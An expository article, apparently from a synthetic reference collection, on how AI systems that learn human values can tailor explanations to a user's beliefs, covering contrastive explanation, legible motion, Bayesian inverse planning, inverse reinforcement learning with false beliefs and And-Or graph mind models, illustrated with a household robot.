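# Explanations fitted to a user's mental state as part of value alignment

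## What it means to fit an explanation to a user's mental state

Value alignment means bringing the values an AI system acts on into agreement with those of the people it serves. Most current approaches learn those values from data about how people behave, according to *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023). In a smaller line of research, the system also shows the person, as it learns, its current estimate of what they want and why it acts as it does. It chooses what to show by estimating what the person already believes. Such an explanation fits the user's mental state, meaning what the user believes, wants, values and intends at that moment.

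Researchers use the phrase "value alignment" loosely. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some papers define it as agreement between two objective functions, while others state a broad goal and give little direction for reaching it. The reviewers define alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that has to work within the cognitive limits of both. Work on explanation usually deals with a narrower problem, in which the system must learn the relative importance of a few goals to a single user. *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence* distinguishes normative alignment, which makes an agent's behaviour conform to human preferences and social norms, from epistemic alignment, which lets people interpret,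 audit and correct what the agent intends.

### The terms, with a household robot

For example, a robot might clean a flat for Mara, whose baby sleeps in the early afternoon. Mara cares about quiet, speed and the electricity bill. A value function gives each goal a weight for how much it matters, and Mara's might be 70% for quiet, 20% for speed and 10% for electricity. The robot does not know these weights at first. Mara could not state them either, but the plans she would accept or refuse reflect them.

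Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. Suppose the robot moves the baby's bottle from the shelf to the dishwasher while Mara is out. When she comes home, she will look on the shelf because she believes the bottle is still there. A prediction based only on the bottle's real position would be wrong, so predicting where she will look requires taking her belief into account.

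An AI system likewise starts with a user model, its estimate of the user's mental state. Chen and colleagues use the term more broadly, for a representation of any property of the user that may be relevant to the support the user gets. They note that a system can fill in the model by questionnaire or by inference from data. The robot's user model might record that Mara wants the floor clean by two o'clock and expects the bottle to be on the shelf.

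The user also has a model of the system, which is what the user believes about the system's goals, knowledge and abilities. Mara may believe that the robot knows about the nap when nobody has told it. Such mistakes can cause misalignment on their own. *Goal Alignment* (2023) builds a formal account around them, in which a person sets a goal with a plan in mind and may be wrong to believe that the robot can follow it. For example, Mara asks for an empty table and pictures the robot carrying plates to the sink. If the robot cannot carry plates, it may empty the table some other way.

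Kambhampati (2020), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, argues that an agent needs to estimate both the person's own goals and capabilities, so that it can help, and the person's model of the agent, so that it can either behave as they expect or explain why it does not. An estimate of what the user believes about the system is second-order. In the flat, it might be the entry "Mara thinks the robot knows about the nap".

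### Three quantities and the gaps between them

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents a game for one human commander and a team of robot scouts, and defines three quantities for it: the user's true values, the system's estimate of those values, and the user's estimate of the system's estimate. As the parties communicate, the system's estimate should approach the user's true values, and the user's estimate of the system's estimate should approach the system's actual estimate. BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an article from one of the institutes behind the game, describes both convergences as anchored by the user's true values. Without that anchor, the two parties could come to agree on something the user never wanted.

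The effect of each gap is easiest to follow with a single weight, the one on quiet.

| Mara's weight on quiet | Robot's estimate of it | What Mara takes the estimate to be | Gap Mara can see | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 20% | 50 points | The robot vacuums during the nap. Mara tells it that quiet matters more. |
| 70% | 20% | 70% | none | The robot vacuums during the nap. Mara suspects a broken timer and resets it. The estimate stays wrong. |
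| 70% | 70% | 20% | 50 points | The robot starts sweeping quietly. Mara expects the vacuum cleaner next and switches the robot off, which it records as a vote against quiet sweeping. |

Mara's correction matches the robot's real error only in the top row. She cannot inspect the robot's estimate, so she compares her own values with what she takes the estimate to be. The gap she sees is therefore the robot's real error plus her misreading of the robot. In the middle row these are 50 points and minus 50 points, so they cancel and she sees no gap, even though the robot's estimate is badly wrong. In the bottom row the robot's estimate is right and the whole gap comes from her misreading, so her feedback makes the estimate worse.

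An explanation addresses the user's misreading of the robot. It doesn't directly fix the robot's error, but it lets the one person who can correct that error see it. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, expresses the same comparison in probabilities. The robot holds a distribution over the values the human might have, and the human estimates that distribution. In their analysis, a match between the two is necessary but not sufficient for alignment. The human's actions must also carry enough information to tell one set of values from another. If Mara understood the robot perfectly but only shrugged, the robot wouldn't learn what she wanted, and the vacuum cleaner would be back the next day.

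### How people explain things to each other

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, on how people define, choose and judge explanations. Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and reports that these answers are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil.

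The person asking usually leaves out the foil. "Why did you vacuum at one o'clock?" can mean "and not at three", "and not with the brush", or "and not in the kitchen first". The matching answers might be that electricity is cheaper at one, that the brush takes twice as long, and that the hall had more crumbs. All three can be true, but only the one that addresses the foil Mara has in mind will be useful to her.

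Contrastive explanations are also easier to give. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Six legs are enough to explain why the program labelled a picture a beetle and not a spider. To explain the label "beetle" without a contrast, the program would have to cite every feature that makes something a beetle.

The review also found that explanations are selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They choose one or two causes from a great many, with some bias, and their choice depends on the listener. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues that Miller describes, participants read a report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. The experimenters told them that the partner already knew about George's character, the circumstances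 of the fight, or neither. Participants cited the cause they thought the partner didn't know about.

Telling listeners more than they need can weaken the effect of the useful information. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the description included irrelevant details, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later study in which the experimenters said they had picked the details at random. People assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason, so an explanation that lists everything can mislead them about which details matter.

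Some philosophers doubt that all explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites one of them, David-Hillel Ruben, who adds that traditional theories could accommodate contrast anyway. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some why-questions have no foil, such as those from people who are merely curious how a fact fits into the world. But they say people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens, as when a user's robot wakes the baby. The dispute therefore matters less for explaining a robot's surprising choices than for the theory of explanation.

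Miller also reports Halpern and Pearl's formal version of fitting an explanation to a listener, which represents the listener's knowledge as the set of situations they consider possible. An explanation supplies facts that rule out situations until the cause is clear. Mara might consider three situations possible: the timer has failed, the robot has no record of the nap, or the robot ranks speed above quiet. "The timer is working" rules out the first. "The nap is in the calendar, and the plan put speed first" leaves only the third. A user who already knew that the calendar was correct would need only the second half of that sentence.

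### Manuals, legible motion and plain language

An explanation is tailored if the system chooses its content, timing or form using a user model or a second-order estimate.

A generic account of how a system works is the same for every user. The robot's manual may correctly state that the robot weighs noise, time and energy and adjusts the weights after feedback, but it doesn't tell Mara which weights the robot holds today or which of them she has wrong. Sending her the robot's entire model would cover that, but Kambhampati rejects this option for most realistic tasks because the model would be hard to transmit and, more importantly, hard for a person to take in. Model reconciliation instead conveys only the differences between the robot's model and hers that make its behaviour look wrong.

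A more closely related idea is behaviour that an observer can understand without a separate explanation. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish explicable behaviour, which stays close to the plan an observer expects, from legible behaviour, which reduces the observer's doubt about what the robot is trying to do. They call behaviour predictable when it leaves the robot few ways to finish a task the observer knows. Papers on robot motion use "predictable" for motion that matches what an observer expects once the goal is known, which is closer to the book's "explicable".

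Legibility has a standard measure. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives it as

legibility = ∫ P(g\* | motion up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt,

with both integrals running from the start of the motion to its end. Here g\* is the robot's actual goal, P is the probability an observer would assign to that goal after watching so far, and f gives more weight to early moments. The result is an average of how strongly the motion points to the right goal, and early hints count most. If a cup and a knife lie side by side, a straight reach is efficient but ambiguous until late. A reach that curves away from the knife at the start takes longer and tells Mara sooner that the robot wants the cup.

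*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that exaggerated motion, such as this curve, can be more legible but less predictable, and that a robot whose goal is obvious can still surprise people with jitter or abrupt replanning. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that, for robots in hallways, the observer's distraction changes the effects of legible motion.

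Legible motion and tailored explanation both depend on an estimate of what the observer believes, but they change different things. A legible robot changes its action and accepts a longer path, while a robot that explains can keep the plan it judged best and change the user's model of it. Explanation can also convey more. Motion can show which of two objects the robot is after, but it is hard to imagine an arm movement that would show Mara that the robot puts 20% on quiet. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a designer can reasonably assume people expect motion in straight lines, but there is no such default for whole tasks, so the system may have to learn what a particular person expects.

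Changing only the tone or reading level of an explanation does not by itself fit it to a user's mental state. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a doctor who explains a diagnosis one way to a patient and another way, perhaps with more jargon, to colleagues. In their account, the doctor adapts to the level of detail at which each listener thinks about disease, which affects which facts are worth stating as well as how to word them. A robot with a "simple language" setting would reword "speed took priority over noise" as "I wanted to finish fast". If Mara mistakenly thinks the nap is in the calendar, neither sentence corrects her. A change in form does count as tailoring when it is based on an estimate of the user's beliefs, for instance when the robot displays its calendar, with the early afternoon blank, because it estimates that Mara believes the nap is there.

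### The argument for explanation as part of alignment

The case for giving an aligned system this ability rests on four premises.

1. Only the user knows the values that the system should serve.
2. The user corrects the system well only when they know what it currently assumes.
3. The system's behaviour alone does not show what it assumes.
4. An explanation shows it only if the system chooses that explanation in light of what the user already believes.

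If all four hold, a system that learns values from a user should also explain itself to that user, and it needs an estimate of the user's beliefs to do so.

The first premise is part of a widely used formal model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes it as a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. Mara and her robot both do well when the flat is clean and the baby is asleep, but the robot doesn't know how much each matters to her. Users may not know their own goals either, and *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* goes further, arguing that there may be no "real goal" to know and that people's actions may reveal their weaknesses rather than their goals.

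The table of Mara's misreadings illustrates the second premise. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposes on similar grounds that an agent should tell the human teaching it how it currently understands the reward. Li and colleagues criticise earlier models of such teaching for unrealistically assuming that the human can simply infer the robot's belief. A result from the scout game itself counts against the premise. BIGAI reports that the robots matched the user's values as early as a quarter of the way through the game, while users could read the robots' values accurately only about halfway through, so useful correction seems possible before the user understands the system well.

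As for the third premise, one action is compatible with many value functions and many beliefs. A robot might vacuum at one o'clock because it ranks speed first, because it is saving on electricity or because it has no record of the nap, and each reason calls for a different correction. *Self-Explaining Social Robots* observes that the interpretability of a behaviour depends strongly on the situation and on what the user knows about the robot's choices. Designers can still make behaviour more informative. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people gave more informative feedback when a robot's motion was legible, with no explanation in words.

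The fourth premise makes the claim about mental states, and an obvious alternative to it is to let the user ask. This would work when the user states a foil, because, as Miller points out, the foil already indicates which part of the system they do not understand, so the system would not have to estimate it. But people often leave the foil unsaid, and Mara, in the middle row of the table, sees no gap and so has no reason to ask about the robot's values.

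## Inferring what a user believes and wants from what the user does

Mara rarely states the question she wants answered, so the robot has to estimate what she believes and wants from what she does. A common method is inverse planning, which looks for the beliefs and goals that would make her action a sensible plan. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares this method to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision infers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning turns beliefs and goals into actions, and an observer infers the beliefs and goals from the actions.

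A user's actions usually have more than one possible explanation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, finished an errand, or just be erratic. To choose among these explanations, an observer needs some prior knowledge of what people tend to want and how they go about getting it.

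### Predicting an action from beliefs and goals

Inverse planning starts with a model of ordinary planning, usually a Markov decision process, which describes a task that unfolds step by step. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or cost of each step. In golf, one of the examples in the 2009 paper, the state includes the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, its result is uncertain, and each stroke has a cost of one. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so it doesn't matter how the ball got where it is.

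A computer can use such a description to calculate Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plans well afterwards.

Mara can't see through a cupboard door, so her situation should be modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state. The agent holds a belief, meaning a probability for each state the world might be in, and after each observation it shifts probability towards the states that made the observation likely. It plans from this belief, so it can sensibly walk to the wrong cupboard, or open a door just to find out what is behind it.

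People do not always choose the best action. Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that they choose better actions exponentially more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call this the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. The constant β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect rationality. If the correct cupboard is worth two units more to Mara than the wrong one and β is 1, she goes to the correct one with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), which is 0.88. If it were worth only half a unit more, she would go to the wrong one 38% of the time. The rule therefore makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones.

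### Working back from the action

Bayes' rule turns these predictions around. For goals alone, it reads

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. The factor before it is the likelihood, which comes from the planning model and the Boltzmann rule. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the product for every candidate goal and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities.

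*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses this method to interpret sentences about what an agent believes, and shows how to carry out the inference one action at a time. The program lists every combination of goal and starting state and weights each by its prior probability. After every action, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that action under that combination.

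Suppose Mara's kitchen has tea in the right cupboard and coffee in the left, and she goes to the left one. The robot considers three possible reasons.

| What Mara wants and believes | Prior | Likelihood of going left | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants coffee and knows it is on the left | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.440 | 0.76 |
| She wants tea and wrongly believes it is on the left | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.088 | 0.15 |
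| She wants tea and knows it is on the right | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.576, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors. Mara's step is strong evidence against the hypothesis that she wants tea and knows where it is. But it doesn't help distinguish between her wanting coffee and her looking for tea in the wrong place, because both make the step equally likely. The odds between those two stay at five to one after she moves, whatever β is.

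The difference matters when the robot has to explain its actions. Suppose the robot goes to the right cupboard one evening to get Mara a drink. It is fetching tea because she once asked it not to make her coffee after six.

If Mara wants coffee and knows where the tea is, she sees the robot pass the coffee by, and the useful explanation is "You asked me not to make coffee in the evening." If she wants tea but has the two cupboards mixed up, she thinks the robot is fetching coffee. The useful explanation is then "The tea is in the right cupboard," and the sentence about evening coffee would confuse her further. If she wants tea and knows where it is, she needs no explanation.

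If the robot always gave the explanation suited to the likelier of the two readings that need one, it would choose the wrong sentence one time in six. It could say both, which is easy in this kitchen but impractical when there are dozens of possible misunderstandings.

More observation helps to separate the readings. Suppose Mara opens the left-hand cupboard, sees the coffee and turns to the right-hand one. The likelihood of her doing this is 0.12 if she wants coffee and 0.88 if she wants tea, since she now knows where the tea must be. The posteriors become 0.31 for wanting coffee, 0.45 for wanting tea and having looked in the wrong place, and 0.24 for wanting tea and having known all along where it was. The robot's best guess is now that Mara was wrong about the cupboards, but she corrected her belief when she saw the coffee, so she no longer needs to be told where the tea is. The robot's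 user model has to track changes in her belief as well as her initial belief.

### Goals in a maze

In 2009, Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way. In the first of three experiments, 16 participants watched animated dots, described as intelligent aliens, move through a grid with three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway along each path, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 participants saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 others saw up to four example paths and predicted how the same alien would move from a new starting position.

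The researchers compared three inverse planning models with a simple heuristic that uses only the latest movement. The models differed in the kinds of goal they allowed. The table shows how closely each model and the heuristic correlated with people's average judgments. The researchers fitted the parameters on one part of the data and tested them on another.

| What the model assumes | Goal during the path | Goal in retrospect | Path from a new start |
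|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, possibly with a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best inverse planning model came very close to people's judgments in each experiment. The heuristic did nearly as well in the first because most of the paths made one goal fairly obvious. The two models differed on paths where the wall had a gap. When an alien walked around such a wall, participants thought it less likely to be heading for B, since it could have reached B faster through the gap. At a point where its latest steps were equally consistent with A and B, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The heuristic gave the two goals about the same rating because it doesn't take into account the path through the gap that the alien didn't take.

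In the experiment on new starting points, people expected an alien to repeat a detour if it had taken the same one from several places, but not if it had made a single small deviation. Bayes' rule produces this pattern without special adjustments. A subgoal explains the detour better than chance does but has a lower prior probability, so it becomes the more probable explanation only when the detours are large or keep recurring.

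### Beliefs and desires together

The maze models assume that the agent knows its surroundings, so they can't represent a mistake like Mara's. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) drops this assumption. In its example, Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he tried anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may only want the night drop box. A stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief, so an observer has to infer the two jointly.

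Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give the full calculation. For a single action it is

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | updated belief, desires) × P(updated belief | percept, initial belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(initial belief, desires, situation).

The product is easiest to read from right to left. The observer starts with a guess about the situation and about what the agent wants and believes. The next factor describes what the agent can see from where it stands. The one after that describes how seeing this changes its beliefs, and the leftmost describes what it would then do, according to the Boltzmann rule.

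In the experiments, a student leaves the office to find lunch on a campus with two parking spots and three possible food trucks: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. The student can see the Korean truck but walks past it, rounds a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that the student liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so a method that looked for goals only among the objects present could not have reached this conclusion.

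In the 2011 study, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs on seven-point scales. The full model correlated with their average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. These correlations fell to 0.67 and 0.11 in a version where the student already knew every truck's location, and to 0.61 and 0.39 in a version where the student never learned anything from looking around.

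The 2017 paper compared the model with a different set of alternatives on 73 scenarios. In another experiment, 176 participants watched someone search for lunch among three food carts. The participants could not see the carts and had to infer their locations from the person's path.

| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
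| Actions cost nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The models are very poor at inferring beliefs when they leave out mistakes or effort. A person's walk around a building is evidence of what they expect to find there only if the walk takes effort.

Some of the other results are weaker than they look. The first 2017 experiment has the same 78 original scenarios as the 2011 study and the same make-up of participants, including one man who misunderstood the instructions. The two papers appear to analyse the same ratings, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The model's fit to the desire ratings comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of path. Once the researchers controlled for path type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios did not correlate significantly with people's ratings. For beliefs, a model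 based on simple motion cues did as well as the full model, but it used ten weights fitted to the ratings, and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters.

In both papers, the model fits beliefs less well than desires. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2011 that this is because actions reveal desires more directly. For example, a person who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows so directly what the person believes is in it. This is a problem for a robot that explains itself, because it needs to know about the user's beliefs most.

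All these correlations compare a model's inferences with those of people watching the student. The student was a small shape on a screen with no real desires, so neither set of inferences could be checked against the truth. The results show that the model predicts what observers conclude, but observers can be wrong. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility in 2017, writing that people may attribute too much rationality to others. They expect the model to be most accurate about movement towards things like food, where people may in fact plan efficiently.

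This is a serious gap for the robot's user model, because the robot needs to be right about Mara herself. The studies are more directly useful for its second-order estimate, where the robot has to predict what Mara will conclude from watching it, because the model predicted observers' conclusions well.

### When the user is wrong about how things work

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* that if we model people as reward-seeking agents, inferring their mental states is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning. In practice, though, inverse reinforcement learning usually infers only the reward and assumes that the person's beliefs about how the world works are true.

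In the kitchen example, this assumption rules out the reading in which Mara wants tea but looks in the wrong place. If the robot gives coffee and tea a prior of 0.5 each and assumes that she knows where both are, the probability that she wants tea falls to 0.12 after she steps to the left. When the robot allowed for a false belief, the two readings in which she wants tea had a combined probability of 0.24. Ruling out mistakes therefore halves the probability of tea, even though Mara may have stepped left to get tea.

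Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, drop the assumption for one kind of belief, namely what a person expects their own actions to do. Someone who skids on an icy road didn't want to skid. The steering would have been fine on the road they had in mind. The paper starts from a common model in inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q(s, a)), with

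Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

Here R is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The expectation E depends on T, the probabilities of the next states. Standard methods set T to the real dynamics and find the R that best explains the person's actions. Reddy and colleagues first give the person tasks with a known R and look for the T under which the person's actions make the most sense, a method they call inverse soft Q-learning. They then use this estimate of what the person believes to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

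Many different beliefs can explain the same behaviour. If the person has only ever tried to reach one target, a T in which every action leads straight to that target explains everything they did. The researchers address this ambiguity by using several training tasks, or by restricting T to outcomes that some real action could produce.

In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues gave an artificial user badly wrong beliefs about the effects of its actions. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover what this user wanted, but succeeded when given the beliefs that their new method had learned. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach. They connect the rival method's difficulty to Armstrong and Mindermann's theoretical analysis of how hard it is to infer a person's rationality and preferences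 together from behaviour.

They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The method learned a slower version of the game, in which their play would have made more sense. The program used that version to work out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then chose the real action that came closest to that result. With this assistance, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

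The improvement doesn't prove that the players really believed in a slower game. Nobody could check their beliefs directly, and the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made landing easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues also note that people may know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because the true one is too much work. This matters for explanation because a sentence about gravity could help a player with a false belief, but a player who knows about gravity and can't calculate fast enough needs a slower game. The method is also limited in practice, since it assumes that the user's beliefs stay the same, and its models of belief had at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks.

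The Lunar Lander program compensated for the players' false beliefs without telling them anything, but an estimate of a false belief could also be used to form an explanation. Reddy and colleagues cite earlier work by Rafferty and colleagues, who inferred students' misconceptions from their moves in educational games and used them to generate personal hints and feedback. That method could only choose from a fixed list of possible misconceptions.

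### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

This inference assumes a known set of goals. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed readings of the user's action, so a goal missing from the list gets none. If the sugar is also in the left cupboard and the robot gives it a prior of 0.2, taken proportionally from the other readings, the posterior for coffee falls from 0.76 to 0.55. If sugar were missing from the list, the posterior for coffee would stay at 0.76.

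The maze experiments show the same problem on a larger scale. The model with one fixed goal was the worst of the four whenever aliens changed direction or took detours. Its best-fitting β in the first experiment was 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model that let goals change, because it could fit a change of direction only by treating it as carelessness. A robot that considers too few goals would tend to conclude that Mara is erratic.

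As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues propose in the 2009 paper that the observer choose between whole families of goals by how well each explains all the behaviour so far. In each of their three experiments, the family that best explained the behaviour also best matched people's judgments. This helps the robot choose among the lists of goals it has, but someone still has to think of including sugar in one of them.

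**A correct model of planning.** Five of the food-truck animations showed a student taking the longer way round to check the far spot. No combination of beliefs and desires in the model could justify this route, but people still rated the students' mental states. These scenes produced most of the model's largest errors in 2011, and the 2017 analysis left them out. Real users often act inefficiently too. Mao and colleagues point out that limited information, limited minds and limited time restrict people's rationality, and that current frameworks do not properly account for this.

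Chan and colleagues measured how much a wrong model of a person's planning harms reward inference. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and the illusion of control, and then tried to infer the rewards these people were pursuing. They used simulation because real people's true rewards are unknown, so there is nothing to check the inferences against. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than making no inference and keeping the prior. With the correct model of the bias, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did, provided the bias had the right strength and there was enough data.

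In their driving example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether they prefer high or low speed, so an observer learns nothing about the preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they prefer high speed, but stays in lane if they prefer low speed. Chan and colleagues also found evidence that getting the type of bias right is enough, even without knowing its exact strength. This is encouraging because nobody is likely to know exactly how short-sighted Mara is.

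Another option is to learn the connection between behaviour and mental states from data, without assuming any planning model, but this takes many examples. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a neural network called ToMnet for this purpose. According to a calculation by Jara-Ettinger, cited by Mao and colleagues, ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant, and an infant who learned the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

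Even with the right planning model, inverse planning takes a lot of computation. Exact planning under partial observability is intractable in general, and the food-truck studies relied on approximations for very small worlds. Approximate solvers can now handle problems with millions of states, but inverse planning has to solve the planning problem again for each combination of beliefs and desires being tested.

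The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes, but only of an assumed kind. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference with this rule tolerates many kinds of error in the model of behaviour, whereas inference that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. That is a good reason to prefer the Boltzmann rule, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can still lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their result does not show how often this would happen with real users.

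Habits are a likely source of error, because the rule treats mistakes as independent, so that they should average out over time. Suppose Mara wants tea every morning and knows where it is, but always opens the left cupboard first because it is nearer the door. Each time, the robot multiplies the odds of coffee against tea by 0.88 ÷ 0.12, or about seven. After three mornings, the odds that she wants coffee, compared with wanting tea and knowing where it is, have risen from 1.25:1 to about 500:1. More mornings would make the robot more certain. It could avoid the error by including the habit in its planning model, or by asking her why she starts on the left.

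## Graphical models of a user's mind

In the tea and coffee example, the robot had to choose among three readings of a single step. A whole task has many steps, and Mara may have her own plan or a mistaken belief at each one, so a list of every possible reading soon becomes too long to write down. A graphical model divides a mental state into variables and records which variables depend directly on which others. The robot can keep two copies of the same graph, one with its own goals, actions and beliefs and the other with its estimate of Mara's, and compare them node by node. If the copies differ only on who fetches the plate, the robot only has to explain that. With just a single score for how confused Mara is, the robot could tell that she needs an explanation but not which one.

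Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, point out that this comparison relies on the two graphs having the same structure. The robot can then check at any moment whether the user's most probable mental state equals its own, and explain itself only when the two states differ. They add that the two models differ in the more general case.

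### A salad as an And-Or graph

An And-Or graph is a compact description of all the ways to do a task. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a person and a robot making a salad. They must take three heads of lettuce from a basket, cut each one with a knife, put the pieces on a plate and serve the salad.

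An And node stands for a task whose parts all have to happen, usually in a certain order. "Make a salad" is an And node, and so is "prepare the lettuce", which consists of taking the lettuce, placing it on the board and cutting it. An Or node stands for a choice between alternatives, exactly one of which happens. If either Mara or the robot can fetch the plate, "get the plate" is an Or node with two alternatives. The actions at the bottom of the graph, such as picking up the knife, don't divide any further, and each has preconditions and effects. For example, cutting requires a lettuce on the board and changes it from whole to cut.

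The graph is G = ⟨A, F, T, V, R, P⟩. A is the set of these smallest actions, and F is the set of object states that matter to the task. T gives the state that results from an action in a given state. V contains the And and Or nodes, R the rules for expanding them, and P the probability of each alternative at an Or node. This format saves space. With five independent two-way choices, the graph stores ten alternatives but covers 32 complete plans.

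A parse graph is an And-Or graph with one alternative chosen at every Or node. Gao and colleagues use it to represent one agent's mental state at one moment. It contains each partner's current sub-task, the action each should be performing, and the state each believes the objects are in. After one lettuce is cut, for example, the robot might expect Mara to get the plate, but she reaches into the basket for another lettuce.

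| Entry | Robot's own parse graph | Robot's estimate of Mara's |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's sub-task | Get the plate | Prepare the lettuce |
| Mara's action | Pick up the plate | Take a lettuce |
| Robot's sub-task | Prepare the lettuce | Get the plate |
| Robot's action | Cut the second lettuce | Pick up the plate |
| Objects | One lettuce cut, plate in the cupboard | One lettuce cut, plate in the cupboard |

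Mara is right about the objects but wrong about who does what, so a useful explanation is "I'm doing the lettuce, and I was counting on you for the plate." If she had gone back to the lettuce because she thought the plate was already on the table, the last row would differ too, and the robot would do better to tell her that the plate is still in the cupboard.

### Explaining a blurred photograph

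Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *X-ToM*, built a system that uses such graphs to explain what it recognizes in photographs of people. The system has the sharp photograph, while the user sees a blurred copy and has to work out, for instance, whether the person in it is walking or running. If the user asks where the left arm is, the system answers by unblurring a circle of the picture, called a bubble.

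Here the And-Or graph describes the human body. Its And nodes divide the body into parts, and its Or nodes represent alternative divisions. The system uses three parse graphs of the And-Or graph.

| Parse graph | What it represents | Where it comes from | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | What the system detects in the photograph | Vision algorithms | Supplies the content of explanations |
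| U-in-M | What the system thinks the user has understood | The user's questions and the dialogue so far | Helps to choose the next bubble |
| M-in-U | What the user thinks the system can detect | A test after the game | Scores the explanations |

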